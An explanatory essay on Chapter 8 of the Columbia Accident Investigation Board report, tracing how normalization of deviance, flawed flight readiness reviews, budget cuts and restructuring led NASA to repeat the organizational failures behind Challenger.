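# "History as Cause": the Columbia report on why NASA repeated the failures behind Challenger

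## The two shuttle losses and how the chapter came to be written

The US space agency NASA began flying its space shuttles in 1981 and lost two of them in flight. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. Seven people died each time. The thirteen-member Columbia Accident Investigation Board (the Board), led by retired admiral Harold Gehman, investigated the second loss for nearly seven months. In its August 2003 report, the Board gave NASA's organization as much weight as the hardware among the causes. The last of the report's four chapters on why the accident happened is Chapter 8, "History as Cause: Columbia and Challenger". Its thesis is that the same organizational failure lay behind both losses and that NASA had not repaired it in the seventeen years between them. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist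 who had written a book about Challenger, drafted the chapter.

### What broke

At launch, a shuttle had three main parts. The orbiter was the winged craft that carried the crew. A large external tank held the liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen that fed the orbiter's engines. Two solid rocket boosters, one on each side of the tank, supplied most of the thrust.

The company Morton-Thiokol made the boosters in Utah, in segments that workers stacked and joined at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Each joint had to hold in burning gas. Two rubber rings, the O-rings, did the sealing, with the second meant as a backup to the first. Rubber stiffens in the cold and is slower to close a gap. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, an article from the winter of 2025–26, Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching below 53°F, and the temperature at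 liftoff was 36°F. Amy Shira Teitel, in an account for the History channel, describes a puff of black smoke at the foot of the right booster while the shuttle was still on the pad. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which everyone calls the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, traced the loss to that booster. The seals had failed in the joint between its two lowest segments, hot gas had blown through, and the hydrogen in the tank had burned. (Two passages in the Board's later report put the failed joint on the left booster. That is a slip.)

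The damage to Columbia began with the insulating foam on its fuel tank. The liquid hydrogen inside had to stay at about minus 423°F, and the foam, about an inch thick over most of the tank, kept the fuel from boiling and ice from forming outside. Around the struts that held the orbiter's nose, workers sprayed the foam on by hand and shaved it into a ramp. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), launch film showed that the left ramp came off 81.7 seconds after liftoff on 16 January 2003 and hit the left wing at 81.9 seconds. Sources cite both the separation and the impact as the moment of the accident.

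The piece of foam was roughly two feet long and weighed perhaps a pound and a half. It could do damage because something so light slows almost at once in moving air. In about a fifth of a second, the foam slowed from 1,568 to 1,022 miles an hour while the shuttle kept accelerating, and the wing hit it at about 545 miles an hour. The carbon panels along the wing's front edge could withstand extreme heat but were not designed to withstand an impact, because the original specification assumed that debris would pose no threat during launch.

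The crew did not notice the strike, and ground staff found it only the next day, when they reviewed the film. The mission ran its planned sixteen days. During re-entry, air that was probably hotter than 5,000°F entered through the hole and melted the aluminium structure behind it. The wing failed over Texas, sixteen minutes before the scheduled landing.

### The same two questions, seventeen years apart

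NASA knew about both faults before the accidents. O-rings had come back from earlier flights with burn damage, and foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions for which the Board could find usable pictures. Each time, NASA's staff had discussed the damage and cleared the next launch in a formal procedure, the Flight Readiness Review.

This was a series of meetings before every launch, each at a higher level of management. At the lowest level, the engineers responsible for a part, many of them working for contractors, reviewed what had gone wrong on earlier flights and gave their reasons for thinking the next one was safe. Managers at each higher level heard a shorter version, reached agreement and signed. By the final meeting, every known problem had been either fixed or classified as an acceptable risk. The most senior managers depended on the engineers for the analysis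 and could hardly redo it themselves.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the part of the report that contains Chapters 5 to 8, sets out the two questions the Board began with. Why had NASA kept flying when it knew that foam was hitting the orbiter? And once foam had hit Columbia on this flight, why did managers decide that it was no danger, although their engineers were worried? The Rogers Commission had started from the same questions in 1986, but about O-rings instead of foam. Sally Ride, a physicist and former astronaut who served on both panels, spoke of "echoes" of Challenger.

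Engineers were worried before both shuttles were lost. On the evening before Challenger's launch, 34 people in three places argued by telephone for two and a half hours. Thiokol's engineers wanted a delay, but Thiokol's managers overruled them after NASA objected. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for military satellite pictures of the wing, and NASA's managers turned the request down.

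In June 1986, the Rogers Commission heavily emphasised communication in explaining the Challenger accident. It called the launch decision flawed and found that those who made it did not know the recent history of the O-rings, or that Thiokol's engineers still objected. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that they would have launched had they known everything. But its report also had a chapter called "An Accident Rooted in History", followed by one on NASA's silent safety programme and one on pressures on the system. The idea that history belonged in the explanation was already seventeen years old when the Board took it up. Chapter 8 added an argument about how the factors in those chapters produced one another, and applied it to a second accident.

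### Vaughan's book and its claim

Vaughan had come to Challenger looking for a case of an organization that had broken rules, and the Rogers Commission's report seemed to supply one. She told Columbia Magazine that the disaster looked like the work of "amoral, calculating managers". Then she read the underlying documents in the National Archives and changed her mind. While reading one exchange between a commissioner and a NASA manager who had pushed for launch, she realized that the commissioner did not understand NASA's technical language, and so did not understand how the decision had come about. The managers had followed a clear procedure for making decisions.

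Vaughan's 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, explains the disaster by what she called the normalization of deviance, the process by which an organization comes to treat repeated departures from its own standard as normal and acceptable. The standard here was the design, which allowed no damage to the O-rings. Engineers found some, judged that the joint could tolerate it, and flew again. Later damage then looked like more of something they already understood. The standard loosened through conscientious work, as people did their analyses, held their reviews and signed their forms. Vaughan did not mean that they knew the rule and ignored it.

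Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared launching with known faults to Russian roulette. The Board, following Vaughan, rejected the comparison in Chapter 8. Someone who plays Russian roulette knows that the next shot may kill, but NASA's people judged one launch at a time and did not believe they were taking such a chance, so their conduct looks like a gamble only in hindsight.

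Vaughan's account of what most managers believed is persuasive, but the Board stated two of its limits. Not every engineer shared the comfortable view in the months before Challenger, so the belief that had become normal was the dominant one, held chiefly by management. The belief could also be sincere and still rest on poor work, and the Board found that the engineering analysis behind both decisions to accept the risk was incomplete. If Vaughan is right, the managers did not knowingly gamble with other people's lives, but they could still be at fault for their errors. The Board also wrote that individuals remain accountable for what they do.

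### How the book became a chapter

Most of what outsiders can know about the drafting comes from one participant, Vaughan. In *NASA Revisited* (2006), she reconstructed the year after the accident from more than 1,200 emails, her notes of telephone calls and the successive drafts. Her account is careful, but she had a stake in the events it describes.

The loss of Columbia did not surprise her, since she had predicted another accident in the last paragraph of her book. But she was astonished a day later, when the shuttle programme's manager held up a block of foam for the press and said of the earlier strikes, "We were comfortable with it." She also received an email headed "Déjà Vu All Over Again!" from NASA's former booster manager, who had played a large part in the decision to launch Challenger.

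Gehman read the book about two weeks after the accident and began urging his colleagues to read it, in hallways and at lunch. Vaughan didn't know this when she travelled to Houston to brief the Board on 22 April 2003 and testify in public the next day. She expected tough questioning, but staff members asked her to sign their copies. The group studying NASA's decisions, which included Ride and an Air Force safety chief, General Kenneth Hess, had already concluded that the foam was another case of normalized deviance.

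The investigators had the theory before they had most of their evidence, which is a reason for scepticism, because reading a book about Challenger may well have led them to see the same pattern in Columbia. Two details in Vaughan's account count against this suspicion. First, the group also looked at other technical problems from the same years and found that NASA, under the same pressures, had stopped launches and fixed the fault, so its members did not see normalization everywhere. Second, Vaughan's own comparison found differences between the two accidents. In April she had no evidence that production pressure (the push of schedule and cost) had directly affected the decisions about Columbia, as it had for Challenger. She got that evidence only around July, from a detailed report by one of the Board's field investigators. This was still not a blind test, and Vaughan notes that nobody who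 wrote to her disagreed with her and that most of those who wrote were already critics of NASA.

In June the Board moved to Virginia to write. Its outline at that point ranked the organizational causes in declining order of importance, across three chapters. Vaughan thought that readers would find the ranking confusing, and that it was wrong in any case, because the causes had worked together. She proposed to treat them as equals and offered to write a further chapter, as an experiment, to show the links. Gehman, who doubted that history could count as a cause, let her try. At the end of the month she joined the staff as a paid researcher, signed a nondisclosure agreement and accepted that the text would belong to the Board. (Columbia Magazine has her invited to sit on the Board. By her own account she was a consultant and then a member of staff.)

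She sent in a draft on 21 July, and Gehman accepted it at once. The Board objected to its length and to its style, which someone called "bombastic and poetic", and she cut it from 25 single-spaced pages to 18. In August, thirteen readers from different disciplines spent four hours reviewing the text line by line. They corrected technical points, changed "economic" to "budgetary", and added "without thorough hazard analysis" where the draft said that NASA had proceeded. One reader questioned the phrase "the Board strongly believes", asking whether the Board believed it at all, but the phrase remained in the published chapter.

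One substantive deletion was a sentence in the draft saying that responsibility reached higher than middle managers, three of whom it named. The published chapter still makes this point in more general terms, assigning some of the blame to the White House, Congress and NASA's leaders. Vaughan concludes that the chapter kept all her original points and left the causal argument intact.

Other people reorganized Chapter 7 in the last weeks, while she and Hess were away, and in her judgment it lost the connection it had drawn between NASA's organization and the failure of its safety system to intervene. That left more for Chapter 8 to explain. Chapter 5 covers the politics and budgets of the years after Challenger, Chapter 6 the decisions about foam, and Chapter 7 the agency's structure, culture and safety offices. In Chapter 8 the Board joined these subjects into one sequence. Before both accidents,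 decisions in Washington changed the organization, and the organization shaped the judgments of engineers and managers.

The chapter's authorship affects its value as evidence. It was published in the Board's name, though Gehman let the *New York Times* know who had written it. Six of its 49 endnotes cite Vaughan's book, so citing both the book and the chapter on Challenger is close to citing a single source. The chapter's account of Columbia rests on the Board's own work, which included more than 200 formal interviews and some 30,000 documents.

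### NASA's first answer

At the April hearing, John Logsdon, a space-policy scholar on the Board, asked Vaughan whether NASA had ever consulted her about her book. She replied that everybody had called, even her high school boyfriend, "but NASA never called." Her answer made the news, and NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, remarked sourly that book sales must be up.

Then a NASA associate administrator called Vaughan. He was friendly throughout the two-hour call, but denied that the two accidents had anything in common. He took her through all the changes the agency had made after Challenger. He had overseen them, which perhaps explains why he was confident in them and had difficulty seeing what had become of them. Vaughan could not tell whether he was sincere or giving her the official line, and she later learned that many others at NASA had rejected the comparison outright.

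The report came out on 26 August. At O'Keefe's press conference the next morning, the first question was whether he had read Vaughan's book. He answered that everyone was reading it and that some of his people had been in touch with her months before. An Associated Press reporter checked this with Vaughan, heard about the April call, and phoned the same associate administrator, who admitted that he had been wrong. Vaughan was immediately invited to dine at headquarters. She attributed the invitation to the press, but the associate administrator met her at the elevator, apologized, and earnestly explained why he had believed what he told her in April.

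The extent of the change of mind is harder to judge. As the dinner broke up, two administrators pointed out to Vaughan that the main engineers who had been worried in the two cases had similar personalities, and asked her why changing the engineers was not the answer. In October, forgetting that Vaughan was sitting next to him, the official in charge of a retreat for NASA's top leaders advised them to read the Board's report carefully, because "not everything in it is true".

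## How repeated damage came to be classed as acceptable

The shuttle's designers required that hot gas never touch the O-rings and that the fuel tank shed no debris that could endanger the orbiter. The orbiter's heat shield had to withstand only impacts of under 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a penny that has fallen one foot. Both kinds of damage occurred within the first two flights. After the first, in April 1981, workers had to replace more than 300 tiles of Columbia's heat shield. After the second, that November, they found an O-ring that hot gas had eroded to a depth of 0.053 inches.

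In Chapter 8, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board says the turning point in each case was the first decision to tolerate the damage and fly again, because it set a precedent. When later damage was worse, engineers widened their idea of normal behaviour to include it. The Board compares their body of experience to "an elastic waistband".

The O-ring analysis shows how damage could come to be treated as within a safety margin. In February 1984, gas damaged the rings in two joints on one flight. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed in the laboratory. That left a margin of about 5 percent, and the calculation assumed that the ring had sealed in the first place. According to the Rogers Commission, staff at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, concluded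 that the erosion was no reason to stop launching.

In April 1985, a ring in a booster's nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches to erosion, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and gas began to erode the backup ring behind it. NASA blamed a leak test, run at too low a pressure to reveal a bad seal, and adopted a higher pressure. But the test blew holes in the protective putty, which let hot gas through to the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 to 88 percent. Engineers at NASA and Thiokol knew of this side effect and accepted it because they wanted to be sure that the rings sealed.

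The first known loss of foam from the ramp that later caused Columbia's destruction was in June 1983, when a 19-by-12-inch piece fell off. NASA logged it as an In-Flight Anomaly, which meant some part of the agency had to solve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. Staff repaired the orbiter's tiles and closed the anomaly, but their review papers did not mention correcting the loss of foam.

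### "In-family"

By 1993, staff were describing the debris as "in-family" when they closed foam anomalies. NASA's definition of the term, which the Board reprints, was a problem "previously experienced, analyzed, and understood". NASA had experienced foam loss, but it had never done a thorough hazard analysis of it, and the Board's experiments cast doubt on NASA's explanation of why foam came off.

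NASA used other labels just as loosely. After a large loss of foam in June 1992, one office closed the matter as an "accepted risk" and another as "not considered a flight or safety issue". These labels conflict, because an accepted risk is still a safety issue. NASA's definition also required an accepted risk to arise from circumstances unlikely to recur, but foam came off on most flights.

In *System Effects*, a later essay on the two accidents, Vaughan distinguishes three ways the warnings misled people and kept them from adding up the incidents. Some warnings were mixed. A damaged flight would be followed by one with little or no damage, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Others looked weak because the circumstances were so unusual that nobody expected them again. Warnings that came often enough became routine.

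The cold launch of January 1985 shows how a warning could weaken. Gas got past the main O-ring in two joints and left jet-black grease behind it. In one joint, heat also reached the backup ring. Thiokol named low temperature as a factor but concluded that "the condition is not desirable but is acceptable". People thought such cold unlikely to return to Florida, but even colder weather came a year later.

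### The downgrades

NASA ranked parts by the consequences of their failure. In the Rogers Commission's summary, the failure of a Criticality 1 part could mean the loss of the vehicle or lives, while a part rated 1-R had a backup, so both had to fail to cause such a loss. The Board says NASA's official risk classifications fell over time, but the booster joint's rating first rose. According to Chapter 8, NASA raised the joint to Criticality 1, later demoted it to 1-R, and "closed out" the problem in the month before Challenger's launch.

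The Rogers Commission gives a different order of events. NASA rated the joint 1-R, meaning that it had a backup, in November 1980, although tests since 1977 had shown that the joint bent open under pressure and might leave the second ring unable to seal. In December 1982, Marshall accepted this and changed the rating to Criticality 1. NASA then waived its own requirement for a backup less than a week before the next launch. By the Commission's account, the joint stayed at Criticality 1 until the accident, but managers still believed that the second ring would nearly always work, and documents at Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint as 1-R. One Thiokol engineer told investigators, "I thought it was already 1R," when they asked what it would have taken to restore that rating.

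On this account, NASA raised the joint's official risk rating but carried on as before. This supports Chapter 8's point about belief, since NASA stayed confident in the joint even after formally finding that its failure could kill the crew. It also makes the managers look worse, because the official classification was right and they did not act on it.

After a seal failed in April 1985, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, which was meant to hold up flights until someone resolved the problem or justified flying with it. He then waived it for six launches in a row. In December, a Thiokol manager proposed closing the problem, although the repair was unfinished. Asked why, he told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, someone marked the problem closed in Marshall's tracking system, which Mulloy testified was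 a mistake.

The foam history fits the chapter better. Until 2002, NASA had classed every foam loss that it noticed from the ramp as an In-Flight Anomaly. That October, on flight STS-112, a 12-inch piece hit a booster and left a dent three inches deep. NASA's photo analysts recommended that classification again. The Board found that a panel chaired by the shuttle programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, instead gave the tank's engineers an "action", an instruction to find the cause and propose a remedy. Their answer was due after the next launch, and the deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight. The rules did not require anyone to discuss an "action" at a readiness review, and the papers for Columbia's review did not mention the STS-112 foam.

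### What the Flight Readiness Review added

The review was supposed to catch errors of this kind. After the cold launch of January 1985, an 18-page briefing at one of the lower levels included a warning that low temperature had made gas more likely to leak past the seals. The Rogers Commission found that by the time the matter reached the top level, on 21 February, the briefing had been cut to a single chart. The chart omitted temperature and listed the risk as acceptable partly because of "redundancy", although NASA had formally stopped counting on the second ring two years earlier.

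Participants in the review of 31 October 2002, held to clear the flight after STS-112, did discuss the foam, but on poor evidence. One slide wrongly listed the ramp's design as unchanged. Another point was that foam loss was no more or less likely than before, which, as the Board observed, meant that it was just as likely. NASA's safety office put the chance that the area would not lose foam at 99 percent. It had left out several known losses, counted a second ramp that had never shed any foam, and treated flights without pictures as flights without losses. The Board found seven losses in 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10 percent.

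A U.S. House committee concluded in 1986 that the reviews had worked exactly as designed, but could not be expected to stop a flight over a flaw that project managers had already called acceptable. Each review mostly confirmed the judgment it received and gave it more authority.

### Proving that it was unsafe

On the night of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers had a few hours to overturn a judgment that had passed every review. Roger Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would be too slow to seal. In bench tests the year before, an O-ring at 75°F had lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not regained it after ten minutes. But he had no figures for how this would affect a real joint. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, but that he knew the cold was "away from goodness". Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal at 75°F.

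The flight records supported a better argument than anyone on the call made. They compared only the flights with damage, which showed no clear link to temperature. The Rogers Commission later included the undamaged flights and found that all four launches at 63°F or below had damaged seals in the joints between segments, compared with three of twenty at 66°F or above.

Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, at first recommended against launching below 53°F. Mulloy disputed the reasoning, and a senior Marshall engineer said he was appalled by it. Mulloy's best-known remark was "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" By his own account, he was objecting to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, and he doubted that anyone in Utah had heard him. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. A senior vice president told Lund to take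 off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then reversed the recommendation without a vote from the engineers.

Normally a contractor had to convince NASA that its hardware was ready. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund testified to the Rogers Commission, and he said he had not noticed the roles switch. That standard was impossible to meet. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because five of them held even on the day of the accident.

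When NASA asked for final comments, nobody spoke. The senior Marshall engineer insisted that no one had been prevented from speaking, and Boisjoly accepted that managers had the right to decide. But the Board notes that some people with relevant information had kept quiet earlier in the call because they thought it was not their place to speak. It also notes that Thiokol's objectors later said management's authority had intimidated them.

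Columbia's engineers had days to act, and far more of them knew about the problem than in Challenger's case. Staff at Kennedy asked the Defense Department directly for pictures of the wing. Programme managers cancelled the request and apologized to the military for the breach of "proper channels". The Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers, then asked through the engineering directorate at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. Managers wanted the team to show a "mandatory need" but did not explain how, so it had to show that the damage was dangerous before it could get the pictures it needed to find out.

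NASA had responded differently to an earlier debris strike. The day after debris hit Atlantis in December 1988, Mission Control had the crew inspect the heat shield with a camera on the orbiter's robotic arm. The damage was the worst yet seen, and the commander later told the Board that hot gas might have burned through if a thick aluminium plate had not happened to be under a missing tile. Columbia had no robotic arm on its last flight, so its crew would have needed a spacewalk to see the wing's front edge.

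Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, said repeatedly that foam was a maintenance matter. Yet on 21 January she wrote to Dittemore that the case for flying after STS-112 "was lousy then and still is". She saw that the argument was bad but still accepted its conclusion, as we would expect if the belief rested on habit. Her message also makes it harder to excuse the managers by saying they had no reason to doubt.

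Rank also affected who was heard. A tile expert with an office in the shuttle programme reassured the managers, though he lacked the expertise to judge damage to the carbon panels on the wing's edge. Engineers at NASA's Langley centre, who had shared their worries by e-mail, said afterwards that people "need to stick to their expertise". The Debris Assessment Team didn't say in its slides that it wanted pictures, and its members said nothing when Ham asked whether anyone had anything to add. The management team was supposed to meet daily but met five times in sixteen days.

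### The Crater model

With no pictures, the engineers had to estimate the damage. They used Crater, an equation for how deep a projectile goes into a heat-shield tile:

p = 0.0195 · (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ₁^0.27 · (V − V₀)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) · ρ₂^(1/6))

Here p is the depth, L and d are the projectile's length and diameter, ρ₁ is its density, and V is its speed into the tile. V₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and ρ₂ are the tile's strength and density. Engineers had checked the equation against test projectiles of up to three cubic inches. They estimated the foam that hit Columbia at about 1,200 cubic inches, which is the basis for the statement in Chapter 8 that they used Crater 400 times outside its validated limits.

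The Crater model predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath. According to the Board, the engineers discounted this because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small projectiles and did not account for the tile's denser bottom layer. For the carbon panels, they used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and the angle was 21 degrees in the one scenario where the foam hit the panels. Since foam is lighter than ice, the engineers judged that the panel would hold.

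In this case, the engineers themselves explained away two warnings, even as they kept asking for pictures. They had come to share some of the agency's confidence about foam, and the managers heard a firmer version of their conclusion that left out most of the doubts. Chapter 8 mostly describes a different pattern, in which engineers saw danger and managers would not listen.

### Feynman's roulette

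The Board rejected Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette, arguing that NASA's managers did not believe they were gambling. But Feynman was also criticizing their reasoning. He told the Rogers Commission that when the shuttle flies with eroded seals and nothing happens, people suppose the next flight is less risky and lower their standards a little. This is close to the Board's own account, and the Board quotes him approvingly on the same point elsewhere in its report.

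A simple calculation, added here and not taken from either investigation, shows how little the safe landings proved. If each flight independently has the same chance p of disaster, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest risk that the run does not rule out at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For the 24 flights before Challenger's last, that risk is about 11.7 percent per flight, or more than one in nine. For the 87 flights between the accidents, it is about 3.4 percent, or one in thirty. Real flights were not equally risky, and the average was a poor guide to a launch in unprecedented cold.

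Some of the people closest to the joint did see the danger. In July 1985, Boisjoly wrote to Lund that the "mistakenly accepted position" had been to fly without fear of failure, and warned that a failed joint could cost lives. Another Thiokol manager thought the company should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals, and admitted that the people he had told were "not … the right people". That August, NASA's headquarters received a briefing on the full history of the erosion. The briefing concluded that flying was safe, but the Commission judged it detailed enough to require a repair before the next launch. Roulette describes the risk that managers imposed on the crew, who had not seen the warnings, better than it describes what the managers believed.

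### Differences, and faults that NASA fixed

In Chapter 8, the Board says the two histories had "identical trajectories", but it also describes some important differences. It found no record of growing concern about foam like the one the booster engineers had left. NASA had also expected tile damage from the beginning and had budgeted for replacing tiles, so it was easy to treat foam strikes as part of the same maintenance. Some warnings came from outside NASA. The Board describes a 1990 study by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fishback that estimated the chance of losing an orbiter through tile failure at about one in 1,000 per flight, with debris accounting for about 40 percent of that risk. NASA praised the study but, in the Board's view, made too little use of it.

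By 1985 the engineers who knew the O-rings best no longer thought the damage normal, but their managers overruled them. The view that foam loss was normal had spread much further, and before Columbia's launch there was hardly any organized dissent for managers to overrule. The normalization of deviance therefore explains why NASA kept flying with foam loss better than it explains the last months before Challenger.

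NASA did stop flying for other faults, sometimes for months. Chapter 8 lists damaged wiring and cracked balls in the shuttle's tie-rod assemblies, and Vaughan adds a cracked fuel duct. The Board says NASA responded differently to the wiring and tie-rod faults than to foam and O-ring damage because they were stronger signals, clearly connected to losing a mission.

This explanation is incomplete, because since December 1982 NASA had linked the booster joint just as clearly to loss of the shuttle and its crew in its own paperwork. Vaughan comes closer when she describes the neglected faults as ambiguous problems that the vehicle "seemed to be tolerating". If she is right, repeated safe landings shaped how people saw a fault more than its official rating did. One could test this by counting the flights the shuttle survived with bad wiring or cracked balls before NASA stopped to repair them,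 but Chapter 8 does not give those numbers.

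## How budgets, staffing and structure brought the old failures back

Safe landings may explain why the people who worked with foam stopped fearing it. But NASA had rebuilt its safety system after Challenger so that somebody else would notice if this happened, and nobody noticed. In Chapter 8, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced this failure back to Washington through a chain of causes on three levels, which is what it meant by "History is cause." The White House, Congress and NASA's leaders set budgets and goals. To meet them, NASA changed its structure, its safety offices and the behaviour it rewarded. Those changes affected which problems engineers had the time and money to study, and how managers received their warnings.

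### The repairs and their undoing

The Rogers Commission had recommended a safety office that reported directly to NASA's administrator and had authority over safety work throughout the agency. It also wanted NASA to set a launch rate that matched its resources and to stop managers from keeping problems within their own space centres. NASA did much of this in the 32 months before the shuttle flew again. It moved control of the shuttle programme from the Johnson Space Center to headquarters in Washington. According to Vaughan, it also reviewed every problem on its list of critical parts, included engineers in the higher levels of the Flight Readiness Review and brought astronauts into management.

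The new safety office was weaker than the Commission had intended. NASA gave it no direct authority, and each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. Vaughan thinks the Commission also left a gap by blaming NASA's leaders for the pressure to launch and telling them to match their goals to their resources, although outsiders set those resources.

In 1991, less than three years after flights resumed following Challenger, NASA announced that it would save three to five percent of the shuttle budget each year for five years. The Board says NASA was responding to the view that it had overreacted to the Rogers Commission, and that its many layers of inspection had made safety work bloated and costly.

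The end of the Cold War removed the strongest political reason for human space flight, but NASA kept its ambitions, including an expensive space station. From 1994 the White House budget office made NASA cover any overspending on the station from its human space flight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large programme. Over about a decade the shuttle budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power, compared with 13 percent for NASA as a whole. The shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. The number of NASA employees working on the shuttle at headquarters fell from 120 to 12.

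In 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, gave NASA a reason to think it could do this safely. The committee called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and advised NASA to reduce its oversight and hand operations to a single company. NASA's outside safety panel replied that calling the shuttle "mature" suggested complacency. José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton to protest plans to end the checks that government and contractor engineers made on each other's work. NASA went ahead, and in October 1996 it signed a contract with United Space Alliance, a joint venture of two aerospace firms. The company had to pass safety "gates" before it could earn any performance fee, but it also kept 35 percent of any savings.

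Kraft's word "mature" mattered because a mature vehicle, like an airliner, behaves predictably enough to fly on a schedule. The shuttle was still experimental, and nearly every flight produced anomalies that needed study. Richard Truly, who led the return to flight, had said that NASA would always have to treat it "like an R&D test program". NASA stopped calling the shuttle operational in the airline sense but kept planning as if it could launch on or near any chosen date. Someone who thinks of the shuttle as an airliner sees recurring damage as wear and tear and the people who investigate it as overhead.

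In February 1996 NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, moved management of the shuttle back to Johnson. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme from headquarters, warned that this would restore the flawed arrangement from before Challenger, and resigned when Goldin overruled him. Goldin's successor, Sean O'Keefe, reversed the move in 2002, so NASA was again running the shuttle from Washington when it lost Columbia. So the managers' location can't have been decisive, though the Board found that the years under Johnson had revived old rivalries between the centres.

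### Safety offices that depended on the shuttle programme

The Rogers Commission had called NASA's safety system "silent". In 1986 nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the telephone conference held the evening before Challenger's launch. Safety staff attended the meetings about Columbia's foam strike, but the Board found that they only listened and agreed.

NASA's safety offices were in a poor position to check the shuttle programme because it provided most of their money. Vaughan points out that they also could not run their own tests to challenge an engineering judgment. When NASA needed savings, it cut safety staff, assuming that contractors would take over the work. Some remaining staff held more than one safety post, and one person held at least three.

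NASA also had more paperwork than its staff could keep up with. Its list of critical items tracked 5,396 hazards, 4,222 of them rated at levels that could mean the loss of the orbiter and crew. NASA had issued waivers for 3,233 of the most serious hazards, which allowed it to fly with parts it could not redesign or replace. More than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. From 2001, the programme no longer required Boeing, which did the hazard analysis, to consider the shuttle as a whole. This was a serious gap for foam, which comes off the tank and damages the orbiter. The Board found that responsibility for the foam problem had moved back and forth between the tank and orbiter offices.

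Restructuring also affected the Crater analysis of the damage to Columbia. Boeing was moving this work from California to Houston, and in October 2002 the shuttle programme predicted that the move would increase the risk to missions through 2003, because few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. Managers drew up a transition plan but did not fully carry it out. Columbia's last flight was the first on which the Houston engineers did the analysis without supervision from California, and nobody asked the California team for help.

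This is the best-documented link between NASA's reorganizations and a faulty technical judgment, although the Board does not show that a budget cut caused this move. *NASA Cultures*, part of a NASA volume on the history of space flight, summarizes another explanation for the error, by the historian of technology Alexander Brown. He argues that the Boeing engineers did not know Crater's limits because they encountered it as a computer program, whereas engineers in the 1960s had calibrated their models by hand. Brown also complains that accident investigators trace the history of management but treat engineering as if it had no history. That is a fair criticism of Chapter 8's causal account, in which politics changes the organization and the organization changes engineering, but engineering hardly changes by itself.

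### The February 2004 deadline

By 2001 the space station was $4 billion over budget. The Bush administration agreed to finish only a reduced version and, in the Board's words, put NASA "on probation". If NASA could not keep to its costs and schedule, the station would stay at its reduced size. O'Keefe, then at the White House budget office, presented this policy to Congress and was nominated to lead NASA a week later. The last American part of the reduced station was Node 2, a connecting module, which the shuttle programme calculated it could launch by 19 February 2004.

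Columbia's last flight was a research mission that did not go to the station, but NASA planned to fit the orbiter with a docking adapter afterwards and send it there in October 2003. Any delay to the research mission would therefore have affected later flights. Repairs to other faults had already used up the spare time in the schedule before February 2004. An outside task force had warned that that date carried "significant risk", and NASA's leaders dismissed such doubts.

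The Board believes NASA postponed the foam repair until after Columbia's flight because of this schedule. NASA made time to deal with faults it considered dangerous, but foam was not among them. The Board also says Linda Ham wanted above all to avoid delaying the next flight, STS-114. She had a conflict of interest because she was due to manage launch integration for that flight.

Vaughan had no direct evidence of this pressure until around July 2003, when somebody else found what her theory implied. That could count as a successful prediction, although her colleagues on the investigation knew the theory by then. The deadline also explains the managers' haste in 2003 better than it explains their belief that foam was harmless, because NASA had been accepting foam loss since long before anyone planned Node 2.

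### Forgetting

The Board found that NASA forgot the lessons of Challenger so quickly partly because it flew 87 missions without a major incident. The reforms also contributed, because NASA had added so many procedures, boards and panels after 1986 that people took the changes themselves as evidence that the system was safe.

In note 49 to Chapter 8, the Board describes a more general pattern. After a public failure, an organization puts safety first and spends heavily on finding out what went wrong, which takes money and energy away from its other goals. As the crisis fades, people forget, and outside pressure pushes the organization back towards its ordinary work. Vaughan says it is impossible to know how much of NASA's decline came from this kind of forgetting.

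"Forgetting" seems too mild a word for much of what happened, because NASA's leaders knew the lesson of Challenger and judged, year after year, that they could follow it a little less closely. O'Connor, Garcia and the safety panel all objected openly while the changes were under way, and Kennedy's director threatened to resign over the staff cuts. In March 2000 an independent team warned against "success-engendered safety optimism" and urged NASA to make its safety organization independent again. NASA acted on some of these warnings. It stopped the staff cuts that year, began hiring, and asked for money to make the shuttle safer. But rising operating costs soon used up some of that money, and the five-year plan for upgrades shrank from $1.836 billion to $1.220 billion within a year.

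### Was history a cause?

Gehman initially objected, "History is a scene setter, not a cause." Vaughan answered that past decisions in Washington had changed NASA's structure and culture, and so affected its judgments of risk. She added that NASA's own decisions also mattered, because the first flight with a known fault set a precedent, and each later flight strengthened the belief that the fault was acceptable.

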